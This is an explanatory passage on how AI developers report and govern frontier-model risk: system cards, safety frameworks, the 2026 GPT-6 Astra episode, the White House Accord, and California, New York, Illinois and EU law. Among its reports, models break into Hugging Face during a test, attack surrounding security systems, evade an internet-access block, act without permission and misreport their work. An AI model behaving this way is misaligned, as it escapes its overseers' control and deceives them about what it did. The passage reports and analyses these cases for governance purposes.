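Concentrating on catastrophes is defensible because they may be irreversible, testers have limited time, and other laws already cover discrimination and unsafe products. But a small harm can become a large one when millions of people use the same model. Few of the safety frameworks that METR compared covered discrimination, and Ziosi and colleagues explain that such harms are hard to express as an estimate of risk. A model that ranks job applicants might do well on average and still treat one group badly, and the effect would depend on how each employer used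 the ranking.

System cards cover some everyday harms. The abstract of the Claude Opus 4.6 system card (Anthropic, 2026) lists tests of user wellbeing, honesty and model welfare, but it describes only the dangerous-capability tests as required by the company's scaling policy. A developer can report a poor result on wellbeing without having set any threshold that would oblige it to act.

The summaries at the front of these cards can also be brief. In its summary for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says in one sentence that the model performs similarly to earlier ones on user wellbeing and bias. It also promises four cyber evaluations "in more depth". For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic likewise reports results comparable to those of Opus 4.8. Readers can learn from these comparisons that the new model is about as good as the old one, but not how often either gives a harmful or biased reply.

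Emotional dependence is harder to test because it may develop over months of conversation, which tests of single replies would miss. Effects on work depend on what employers do with a model, so a developer can't measure them before release. Policymakers may not assess these effects either. Bommasani and colleagues, whose recommendations shaped SB 53, excluded labour and the future of work from their report.

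The possible welfare of the models themselves has received more space. According to *Section 5*, an online summary, Anthropic devoted pages 144 to 182 of its Claude Mythos Preview card to whether the model has experiences or interests that matter. The company thinks models are more likely to have them as they approach human-level cognition, and that a distressed model might also behave badly. Good evidence is scarce. In *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Claude Opus 4.7 answers questions about its welfare as though Anthropic had trained it to give those answers. If so, the answers reveal little about whether it has any welfare.

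People also disagree about what to do about this uncertainty. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz describes a paper from CAIS that urges developers to remove any traits that might give an AI a claim to rights. He objects that this would make models less capable and less well aligned, and thinks that anyone who doesn't want AIs with such claims should consider not building them.

### Using a system card in a hospital or a public tender

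A hospital choosing a model can learn from the system card which version the developer tested and what weaknesses it found. It must also check whether the developer fixed those weaknesses in the model or only in its own product. In its June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reported worse replies to users who discussed suicide and self-harm, and some room for improvement on child safety. It largely dealt with these problems by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, the standing instructions the model receives there. A hospital that connects the model to its own software writes its own instructions, so it can't assume it has the fix and needs to test such conversations itself.

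A hospital can learn almost nothing from the findings on weapons about whether a model will leave an allergy out of a patient's notes. To find out, it has to try the model on its own records, see whether staff notice the mistakes, and check whether some groups of patients fare worse. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) points out that an untested diagnostic model can carry more risk when used on many patients than on one, which is a good reason to begin with a small supervised trial. A hospital that had approved Claude Fable 5.1 would also need to read the new version's card and repeat its own tests before switching to Fable 5.2, which PYMNTS reports on in *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

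Public purchasers can compare developers' disclosures before they buy. Free Systems' *Model Cards* does this for many models and points out gaps, which a purchaser could require the developer to fill as a condition of the contract. The purchaser should then test the model on the work it will actually do. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of a system that helps evaluate bids for contracts. The AI and a human reviewer disagreed 2.8% of the time, compared with 3.0% for two human reviewers, both below a preset limit of 5%. This check is useful, but it only measures agreement, so an AI that copied reviewers who had always favoured large suppliers would score well. The purchaser would also need to look at which bidders lose and whether they can appeal.

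An ethics committee can use the card to see which known weaknesses might affect patients. The developer doesn't know who those patients are, so the committee has to ask the hospital who will bear the risk, whether they can refuse, and whether they will share in the benefit. It can also ask the hospital to decide, before the trial begins, at what error rate it would stop the trial.

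## What do developers bind themselves to do when a finding is bad?

Many developers have used thresholds in their safety frameworks to promise in advance how they will respond to a bad finding, much as a hospital can decide before a trial begins at what error rate it would stop. It helps to make this promise before the company knows how much the precaution will cost.

These promises became common after a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company agreed to say at what point the risk from a model would become intolerable and how it would keep its models below that point. It also agreed not to develop or release a model that it couldn't keep below that point. The commitments left each company to choose its own limit and carried no penalty. Twelve companies had published safety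 frameworks by the time SaferAI, a research organisation, compared them in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

### From a test score to a precaution

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a detailed example of such a promise, covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas.

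| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | The model gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a biological threat with no human help |
| Cybersecurity | The model automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable security flaws | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
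| AI self-improvement | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a good mid-career engineer as an assistant | The model is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

OpenAI judges whether a model gives "meaningful help" with known biological threats by comparing it with the tools people had in 2021, and it keeps the same baseline for each new model.

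A model that reaches High in biology or cybersecurity needs safeguards against misuse before OpenAI releases it. A model that reaches High in self-improvement needs only tighter security. A Critical model is dangerous enough to need safeguards while OpenAI is still developing it, even if OpenAI never plans to sell it. In 2025 OpenAI had not yet worked out what those safeguards should be, so the framework requires it to "halt further development" until it has.

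OpenAI begins with automated tests, and chooses in advance a score on each that would suggest a model has reached a threshold. Staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for deeper tests, such as laboratory trials. If the group decides it has, staff write a second report on the safeguards and the risk that would remain. The group then recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards.

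Both halves of this promise depend on the group's judgment. The group uses "holistic judgment" as well as the scores, so a high score doesn't commit OpenAI to finding that a model has crossed the threshold. The safeguards must then "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the group decides what is sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical blog post, praised the framework for covering the risk that a misaligned model poses inside the company, but argued that it "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards don't specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

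OpenAI has made further promises in a second document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*. This document has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control, neither of which is among the three areas in the table.

### Who decides, and who can overrule them

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. Leadership can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company's safety decisions "may be reviewed" with the group, so it is unclear whether the group sees every decision.

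The people who decide whether a model is safe enough are therefore also responsible for the company's income. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades from a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, recommends that OpenAI end leadership's power to override its advisory group. There is a case for leaving the decision with leadership, since someone has to answer for it and an advisory group doesn't run the company, but this means the group can't stop a release by itself.

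Anthropic has an executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, whose job is to ensure the company follows its policy. SaferAI found that Anthropic was the only one of the twelve companies to describe such a post in detail. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors, who in other industries usually check that staff followed policy.

The other three companies' commitments are less clear. The Future of Life Institute could not establish which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release against the wishes of senior executives. It wants Meta to set up audits of its framework. It found no procedure at xAI connecting a crossed threshold to a decision about release. Without such a procedure, a threshold only describes the model and doesn't require the company to do anything when the model reaches it.

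### GPT-6 Astra reaches Critical

OpenAI first had to apply its Critical level in August 2026, to an unreleased model called Astra. After a few days of tests, it concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber abilities. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. It also automatically monitored Astra's reasoning wherever the model worked as an agent.

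Some of OpenAI's other pauses that summer had a different cause. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cyber test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It disclosed the pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). By then, its largest planned training run and a significant share of the work on Astra were still on hold. OpenAI gave both the break-in and the Astra finding as reasons for slowing down, so the slowdown can't be attributed to the finding alone.

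OpenAI's precautions included monitors, which it estimated used about 20% as much computing power as the work they checked. It also accepted delays to its research while engineers rebuilt the systems in which it trains models.

On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large training run. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. In that test, Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In trials led by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the underlying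 computer. It also went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system.

In the same announcement, OpenAI concluded that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) followed on 3 September. A small group of testers would get the advanced cyber abilities first, then members of Daybreak Blue, an access programme for people who defend computer systems. Everyone else would get a more restricted version. When testers tried to trick Astra into forbidden cyber work, it refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve got past the model's own refusals, and OpenAI relies on further filters and monitoring to catch those.

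These limits can also affect ordinary users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse and block it, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

It is unclear whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt development. It continued some training on Astra during August. On a strict reading, the promise applied as soon as the model had the critical abilities, which it may well have had by 7 August. On a looser reading, it applied only when OpenAI confirmed the finding on 1 September. By then the company had decided that its safeguards were adequate, so it would not have had to halt. OpenAI did slow down between those dates, and perhaps that matters more than the wording. But a company that can choose when to confirm a finding can wait until its safeguards are ready. The framework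 had also said that OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached Critical, and on 18 August the company was still planning a revision.

OpenAI's conclusion about the safeguards also depended partly on Astra's good behaviour. In OpenAI's tests, a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra never did. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that when Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own simulations, Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out an unauthorised attack through a software supplier. The two sets of tests gave the models different opportunities to misbehave, so both results can be right. OpenAI's description of Astra as its "most aligned model to date" is therefore hard to accept without qualification.

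### Why GPT-6.1 Astra stayed inside the company

OpenAI made the opposite decision about Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release the model, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the limits users set and for telling them what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. In tests the model sometimes acted without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, or gave a false account of its work.

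The model was also less likely than its predecessors to give up when a task became difficult. Jain described this as a trade-off, because a model that keeps trying when something blocks its way is more useful but also more likely to get around a block that somebody put there on purpose.

OpenAI released the model that had just crossed its highest cyber threshold, then withheld the next one, GPT-6.1 Astra, without announcing that Astra had crossed any new threshold. OpenAI's framework allows this because release depends on the risk that remains after safeguards. A model's reliability in following instructions counts as a safeguard, and Astra was weaker on this. OpenAI sets the passing mark itself, so outsiders can't tell how far Astra fell short or whether an earlier model would have passed. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November, so the company had a newer version ready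 about seven weeks after the announcement.

In August OpenAI had also made a more specific promise about its most urgent security alerts. Staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false. On 20 September a different model, still in training, got around a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitors raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. If this was one of the most urgent alerts, staff missed the 30-minute deadline by about two hours.

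OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. OpenAI has since built a control that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The missed deadline came to light only because the rule set a numerical time limit, since nobody could have checked a promise to respond "promptly" in the same way.

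### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

OpenAI slowed down in 2026 more than its framework clearly required, but over the same period developers were promising less. Since its first scaling policy in 2023, Anthropic had pledged to pause training more capable models if its safeguards were not ready for them. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

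Anthropic reasoned that one company's pause doesn't stop the others. If the most careful developer drops out, less careful ones will set the pace, and the careful developer will lose the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. The new policy relies more on published safety plans and risk reports, and it provides for outside audits.

The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute rejected this reasoning and asked Anthropic to restore the pledge. They listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta among the other companies that had weakened or abandoned promises to pause. One complaint was of a "moving goalpost", because the companies changed their promises as their models approached the limits, and a promise made in advance is supposed to hold when it becomes hard to keep.

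If a pause lasted a year and competitors ignored it, the world might be no safer and the company that paused might be much weaker. But Anthropic's old pledge was useful to outsiders because it depended only on whether the company's safeguards were adequate. Now Anthropic must also judge how far ahead it is, and it knows much less about its competitors' unreleased models than about its own. If the leading companies were close together, each could correctly say that it had no significant lead, and none would have to stop.

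Anthropic's argument is also weaker against short pauses. OpenAI stopped important training for two weeks in the summer and 11 days in the autumn without waiting for anyone else, and it was still releasing new models in November. But those pauses followed security failures, so they don't show that a company would stop for months because of a test result.

Both companies have said they would support a slowdown or pause if others joined. The Future of Life Institute describes these offers as requiring well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time on terms that each could verify. Neither company has specified what would trigger such a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

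### Clauses that depend on competitors

OpenAI's framework allows the company to reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a model at High or Critical without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the reduction publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

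Suppose, using invented figures, that OpenAI's safeguards block 95% of dangerous requests, and a competitor releases an equally capable model whose safeguards block 50%. OpenAI could lower its figure to 70% and still be more protective. If the competitor later fell to 30%, OpenAI could go down to 50%. The requirement to stay more protective than the competitor therefore sets no fixed minimum. The main protection is the requirement not to add meaningfully to the overall risk, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that requirement.

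The duty to announce the change is valuable because regulators and customers would at least know that the standard had fallen. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its announcements about Astra. But competitors can also influence its decisions less visibly. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, one factor is the risk that other companies' models already pose. The framework does not require OpenAI to notify the public when the group takes that risk into account.

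Other frameworks have similar provisions. SaferAI's researchers found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry.

### How outsiders have scored the frameworks

In its comparison, published in December 2025, SaferAI scored all twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It published a quotation and its reasons for each of the 780 scores, so a company that disagrees with a score can point to the passage it thinks SaferAI misread.

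Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, because the frameworks tend to use words such as "severe" without a stated way to measure them. Most scored close to zero on searching for dangers that nobody had yet identified.

The researchers tested whether the scores were low because they had expected too much of a young industry. They combined the best score any company had achieved on each criterion, and found that a company matching all of them would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest for governance (who makes decisions and who checks them), where the best practices together scored 75% and the median was 20%. Companies can copy governance arrangements from banks and airlines, so the difficulty of AI research is a poor excuse for lacking them.

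These percentages measure what companies have written down, not how safe their models are or whether staff follow the policy. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 would have added little to its score, while a detailed promise could have scored well even if OpenAI ignored it. The researchers acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement. The comparison predates Anthropic's February revision, so Anthropic's 34% is for a policy that no longer applies.

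Vague wording may be partly deliberate. Many frameworks say that a company "may consider" a pause or will act "as appropriate". This lets the company respond sensibly to dangers it hasn't foreseen, but it also makes the promise hard to break. California can now fine large developers for violating their own frameworks, which gives them another reason to be vague.

The AI Safety Index of summer 2026 grades companies on more than their written policies. The Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies until 3 June, under 37 headings that include testing, whistleblowing and harm to users. Seven experts graded each company, and the institute averaged their grades. Overall, Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. For safety frameworks alone, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D.

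The two exercises broadly agree that Anthropic leads and that even it falls well short. But the index's four headings for safety frameworks are almost the same as SaferAI's, so that part of the index is not a wholly independent check. Each of the index's experts could also decide how much weight to give each piece of evidence, and their individual grades are confidential, so readers cannot see where they disagreed.

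Some of the institute's choices also favour companies that cooperate with it. Its grades take into account whether a company answered its survey, which only five of the nine did, and whether the company endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. A company could reasonably reject that statement and still test its models carefully. The institute's written criticisms are more useful to policymakers than its letter grades. Anthropic's overall grade was a C+ both before and after it dropped its pledge to pause, so the grade alone would not have revealed the change.

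### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the day after OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page agreement with President Trump. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* describes four layers of control in the agreement. Each company would monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems. An internal team would check that this monitoring works, an independent outside evaluator would assess the safeguards, and a board committee would receive reports from both. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign.

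The Accord fills some of the gaps that SaferAI found, since few companies had described internal checks of this kind. But its four layers cover how a company watches for danger and do not set a level at which it must stop. The Future of Life Institute had found that xAI's thresholds led to no particular decision about release, and xAI could carry out all four layers without fixing this.

The agreement is voluntary and has no legal force, and Trump called it only "morally binding". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that he also described the approach as "self-policing", only months after he ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine advanced models before release. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) sums up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves".

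A company that breaks its commitments would risk embarrassment, and perhaps the President's displeasure, but only if someone finds out. The people best placed to find out are the company's own staff, its board and an evaluator it has hired.

The companies made the promises somewhat more specific on 3 December, when they met officials to set dates. According to CNA, they committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They would also "aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review their compliance. Outsiders can more easily check whether the companies meet these dates than whether the standards are any good, because the companies are writing the standards themselves. The Accord allows for its measures to become law later, and officials could then penalise a company that ignored them.

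## What does the law make developers report, and what can officials do with it?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union each have a law that requires the largest developers to report how dangerous their models are and how they manage the danger. Only the European Union has expressly given its officials the power to take a model off the market.

### Which risks California's law covers

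SB 53 was the first law of its kind in the United States and followed a stricter bill the governor vetoed in 2024, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The heavier duties apply only to large developers. Affiliates' revenue counts towards the $500 million threshold, so a large company can't avoid those duties by moving its AI work into a small subsidiary.

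The reports must cover "catastrophic risk". AGORA's copy of the statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human supervision, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

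This threshold is much lower than the one in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, so a framework that covered only harms on that scale would leave out risks that the statute includes. The law still excludes many serious harms. For example, if a medical model's errors killed one patient in each of 60 hospitals, the law would not cover those deaths because no single incident killed more than 50 people.

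The definition also settles a small part of the argument about marginal risk. A developer may disregard the danger from information that people can already find in similar form elsewhere, but the other source can't be another general-purpose AI model. A company can't claim this exemption just because a competitor's model gives the same instructions.

### What California developers must publish

A large developer must publish a safety framework, review it at least once a year and comply with it. The framework must address ten subjects listed in the Act, including how the developer sets its thresholds and tests for them, what precautions it takes when a model reaches one, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The framework must also explain how the developer reviews the evidence before releasing a model or using one "extensively" inside the company,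 though the Act doesn't define how much use is extensive.

No official has to approve the framework. The developer chooses its own thresholds, so a company that sets undemanding ones can comply fully while doing little. The developer may also change its thresholds, as long as it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days. For example, it could weaken a threshold on 1 March because its new model was about to cross it, release the model on 2 March and explain the change on 31 March.

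The duty to comply covers only this framework, so a developer could break even its firmest commitments without breaching this part of the Act if it had made them in a blog post or a separate policy. To know which promises the state can enforce, readers have to check which document the company published to satisfy SB 53.

Developers must publish the second public document, a transparency report, by the time they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. Smaller developers need to include only the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, any restrictions, and a way to contact the company. Large developers must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The Act doesn't require them to use outside evaluators, so a report may state that none took part.

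The duty applies once a developer makes the model available to any third party for use, even if it sells the model to only a few chosen customers. Lending the model to an outside group mainly for testing doesn't trigger the duty.

It is less clear when an update needs a new report, because the developer's own framework determines which modifications are substantial. In August 2026, Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards on Claude Fable 5, which changed what users could get from the model but not necessarily the model itself. Such a change could alter the risk without clearly triggering a report.

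Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can do so safely, and keep the full version for five years. The Act gives no agency an express right to read the full version, though the attorney general might obtain it through an investigation.

### What California receives in confidence

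A large developer's confidential summaries on internal use are due every three months, but the developer can set another reasonable schedule by informing the Office of Emergency Services in writing. It doesn't need the office's agreement.

The wording leaves several gaps. The Act requires a summary of each assessment but doesn't state how often the developer must carry one out. The developer doesn't have to notify anyone before its staff start using a model. If a summary looks worrying, the Act gives the office no express power to demand the full assessment or examine the model. Smaller frontier developers don't have to send these summaries.

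The summaries on internal use may also stay inside the office. The Act lets officials pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government, but that provision doesn't mention the summaries. The office's yearly report has to cover only incidents. A legislator who wanted to know whether companies were using dangerous models internally would have no clear way to get the summaries that address that question.

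Developers have 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police. The report must give the date, explain why the event qualifies, describe it in a "short and plain statement", and state whether it involved internal use.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July shows how hard it can be to decide whether an event must be reported. Unless the attack led to death, injury or catastrophic harm, it could qualify only as a case of a model deceiving its developer. The law makes an exception for tests that provoke deception, but this might not apply because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. The deception must also show a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the developer is the first to judge whether it does. If the developer decides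 that it doesn't, officials may never receive a report that they could disagree with.

### False statements, penalties and the power to stop a release

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading" statement about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also forbids large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their frameworks. A system card that described three reassuring tests and left out a fourth, alarming one could be misleading even if every sentence in it were true.

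The law makes an exception for statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. This protects a careful finding that later proves wrong, but not a careless claim, even if the developer believed it. The exception is sensible because even good tests leave a lot of doubt, and a developer that feared punishment for every error would report as little as possible. But it also makes a case hard to prove, because the attorney general would need internal messages, earlier drafts or a witness to show that a company didn't believe its own finding.

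A large developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it makes such a statement, fails to file a required document, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. Only the attorney general can bring the case. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million every 26 minutes. The total penalty could be higher if a court counted many separate violations, but the Act doesn't specify how to count them. These penalties apply only to large developers, even though smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and tell the truth.

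**SB 53 gives no official the power to stop a release.** A developer could report that a model had crossed the developer's most serious threshold and start selling it the same day. This would not break the Act if the developer's framework allowed it. The attorney general could seek a penalty if the framework forbade it, but the Act contains no procedure for holding the model back while officials look at the evidence. The legislature aimed "to create more transparency", and left safety to depend partly on developers taking due care.

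### Protection for whistleblowers

Officials who receive only summaries have to rely partly on employees to tell them what was left out. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or use a contract to prevent them from reporting it. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the violation or danger exists.

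The protection covers an employee's reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague who can investigate the problem, but not disclosures to a newspaper. An engineer with no safety duties who finds a falsified test result falls outside these new protections, but can still report the violation under California's general whistleblower law. Contractors and outside evaluators are not employees, so they would need another source of protection.

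Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give anyone who files a report monthly updates on the investigation, and share the reports with the company's officers and directors every quarter. They don't have to share a report with an officer or director who is accused in it.

An employee dismissed after speaking up has to show only that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, to the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the person anyway. The court can order the company to pay a successful employee's legal fees. It can also grant temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the company's conduct would deter colleagues from speaking up. These are probably the strongest provisions in the Act, because they help officials get information that the developer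 hasn't selected.

### New York

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Much of its text is the same as California's, including the definition of catastrophic risk, the four kinds of incident, the transparency report and the ban on false statements.

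Most of the differences make New York's law stricter. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they have good reason to believe that one has occurred. A developer needs the agreement of a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services to report on internal use less often than every three months. The framework must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject, while California requires a description of how the company "approaches" them. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

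The new office can also write rules that require more reporting, including more information after an incident. It may pass summaries of internal-use risk to other government bodies, which could close one of the gaps in California. Large developers pay the office's running costs.

A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a current disclosure statement. The statement lists names, addresses, owners and contacts, but contains nothing about whether the model is safe. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, so a full year would cost $365,000 plus any unpaid share of the office's costs. As in California, the law requires reports but gives officials no power to stop a release because of a bad finding. New York's law has no whistleblower section of its own, so employees there must rely on general employment law.

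### Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois' law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) identify a yearly audit by an independent third party as the law's main advance. The registration and whistleblower rules apply from 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

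To keep the auditor independent, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from making payment depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read those documents on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking.

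The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's section on frameworks and reports. The auditor also assesses the developer's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff the authority to carry out the framework. The auditor doesn't have to decide whether the developer's thresholds are strict enough or whether a model is safe, so a company with a weak framework could pass by following it carefully.

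Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials can request access to the report, but the version they see may also be redacted. The auditor may therefore know that a company's evidence on some point is poor, while redactions prevent both the public and the state from reading about it.

Illinois has New York's 72-hour deadline for incidents and the same maximum penalties, and it protects whistleblowers in much the same way as California. Developers must provide their release summaries in a machine-readable format, which should make it easier to compare models. **Like the other two states, Illinois gives no official the power to stop a release because of what an assessment or audit found.**

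Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the three state laws together amount to a national standard in practice, since developers offer the same models everywhere. All three laws also allow for a federal system. California and New York may accept reports made under an equally strict federal rule in place of their own incident reports. Illinois may accept federal compliance in place of compliance with its entire Act, but only if the federal system also requires independent audits.

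### The European Union's Model Report

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its training used more than 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of the American threshold, so the European rules can cover more models. Developers of models that pose a systemic risk must assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

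The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted in 2025, describes one way to meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must still show that it complies with the duties in some other adequate way. Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign. The Code's Safety and Security chapter covers weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The American statutes have no equivalent category for harmful manipulation.

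Under this chapter, a developer writes a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The developer first describes the model, how it was trained and its expected uses, including any in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. The developer must then explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, how large a safety margin it left, and under what foreseeable conditions its reasoning would no longer hold.

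In its report, the developer must also explain how it identified and estimated each risk, what its tests found, how uncertain it is and which safeguards it uses. For each relevant test, it must include at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more. The developer must also include any reports from outside evaluators or, if it used none, justify that choice.

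American officials get far less than this. In the invented biology trial from the start of this reference, a California official might read only that the model had not crossed the threshold. The AI Office should learn how many volunteers succeeded, what the developer assumed about the step it tested, and why it thought a gap of three people was small enough. Five examples wouldn't show how often a model fails, but they could show that a test was too easy or that the model had refused to attempt the task.

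The report is due by the time the developer places the model on the European market. If the AI Office agrees, the developer can deliver the report up to 15 business days late, provided it acts in good faith and immediately sends an interim version with its reasons for going ahead.

The developer must update the report when it has reason to believe that its justification no longer holds, which could happen after new training, new tools, a serious incident or evidence that a test was unreliable. If the developer changes the model on purpose, it must finish the new assessment before customers get the changed version. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months. It can skip that update if the model's abilities and behaviour haven't changed, if a more capable model will replace it within a month, or if it qualifies as no riskier than a model the developer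 has already assessed.

In Europe, the deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on its type: two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. A cybersecurity breach that causes no deaths or injuries can therefore require a report in Europe when it might not in California.

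The public sees much less than the AI Office. Developers that sign the Code agree to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports, but only where necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The full report isn't due until the model reaches the market, so developers can use a model internally before submitting one. The AI Act requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass the computing threshold, so the Commission may know about a powerful model months before it receives a full account of the risk.

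### What the Commission can demand, restrict or fine

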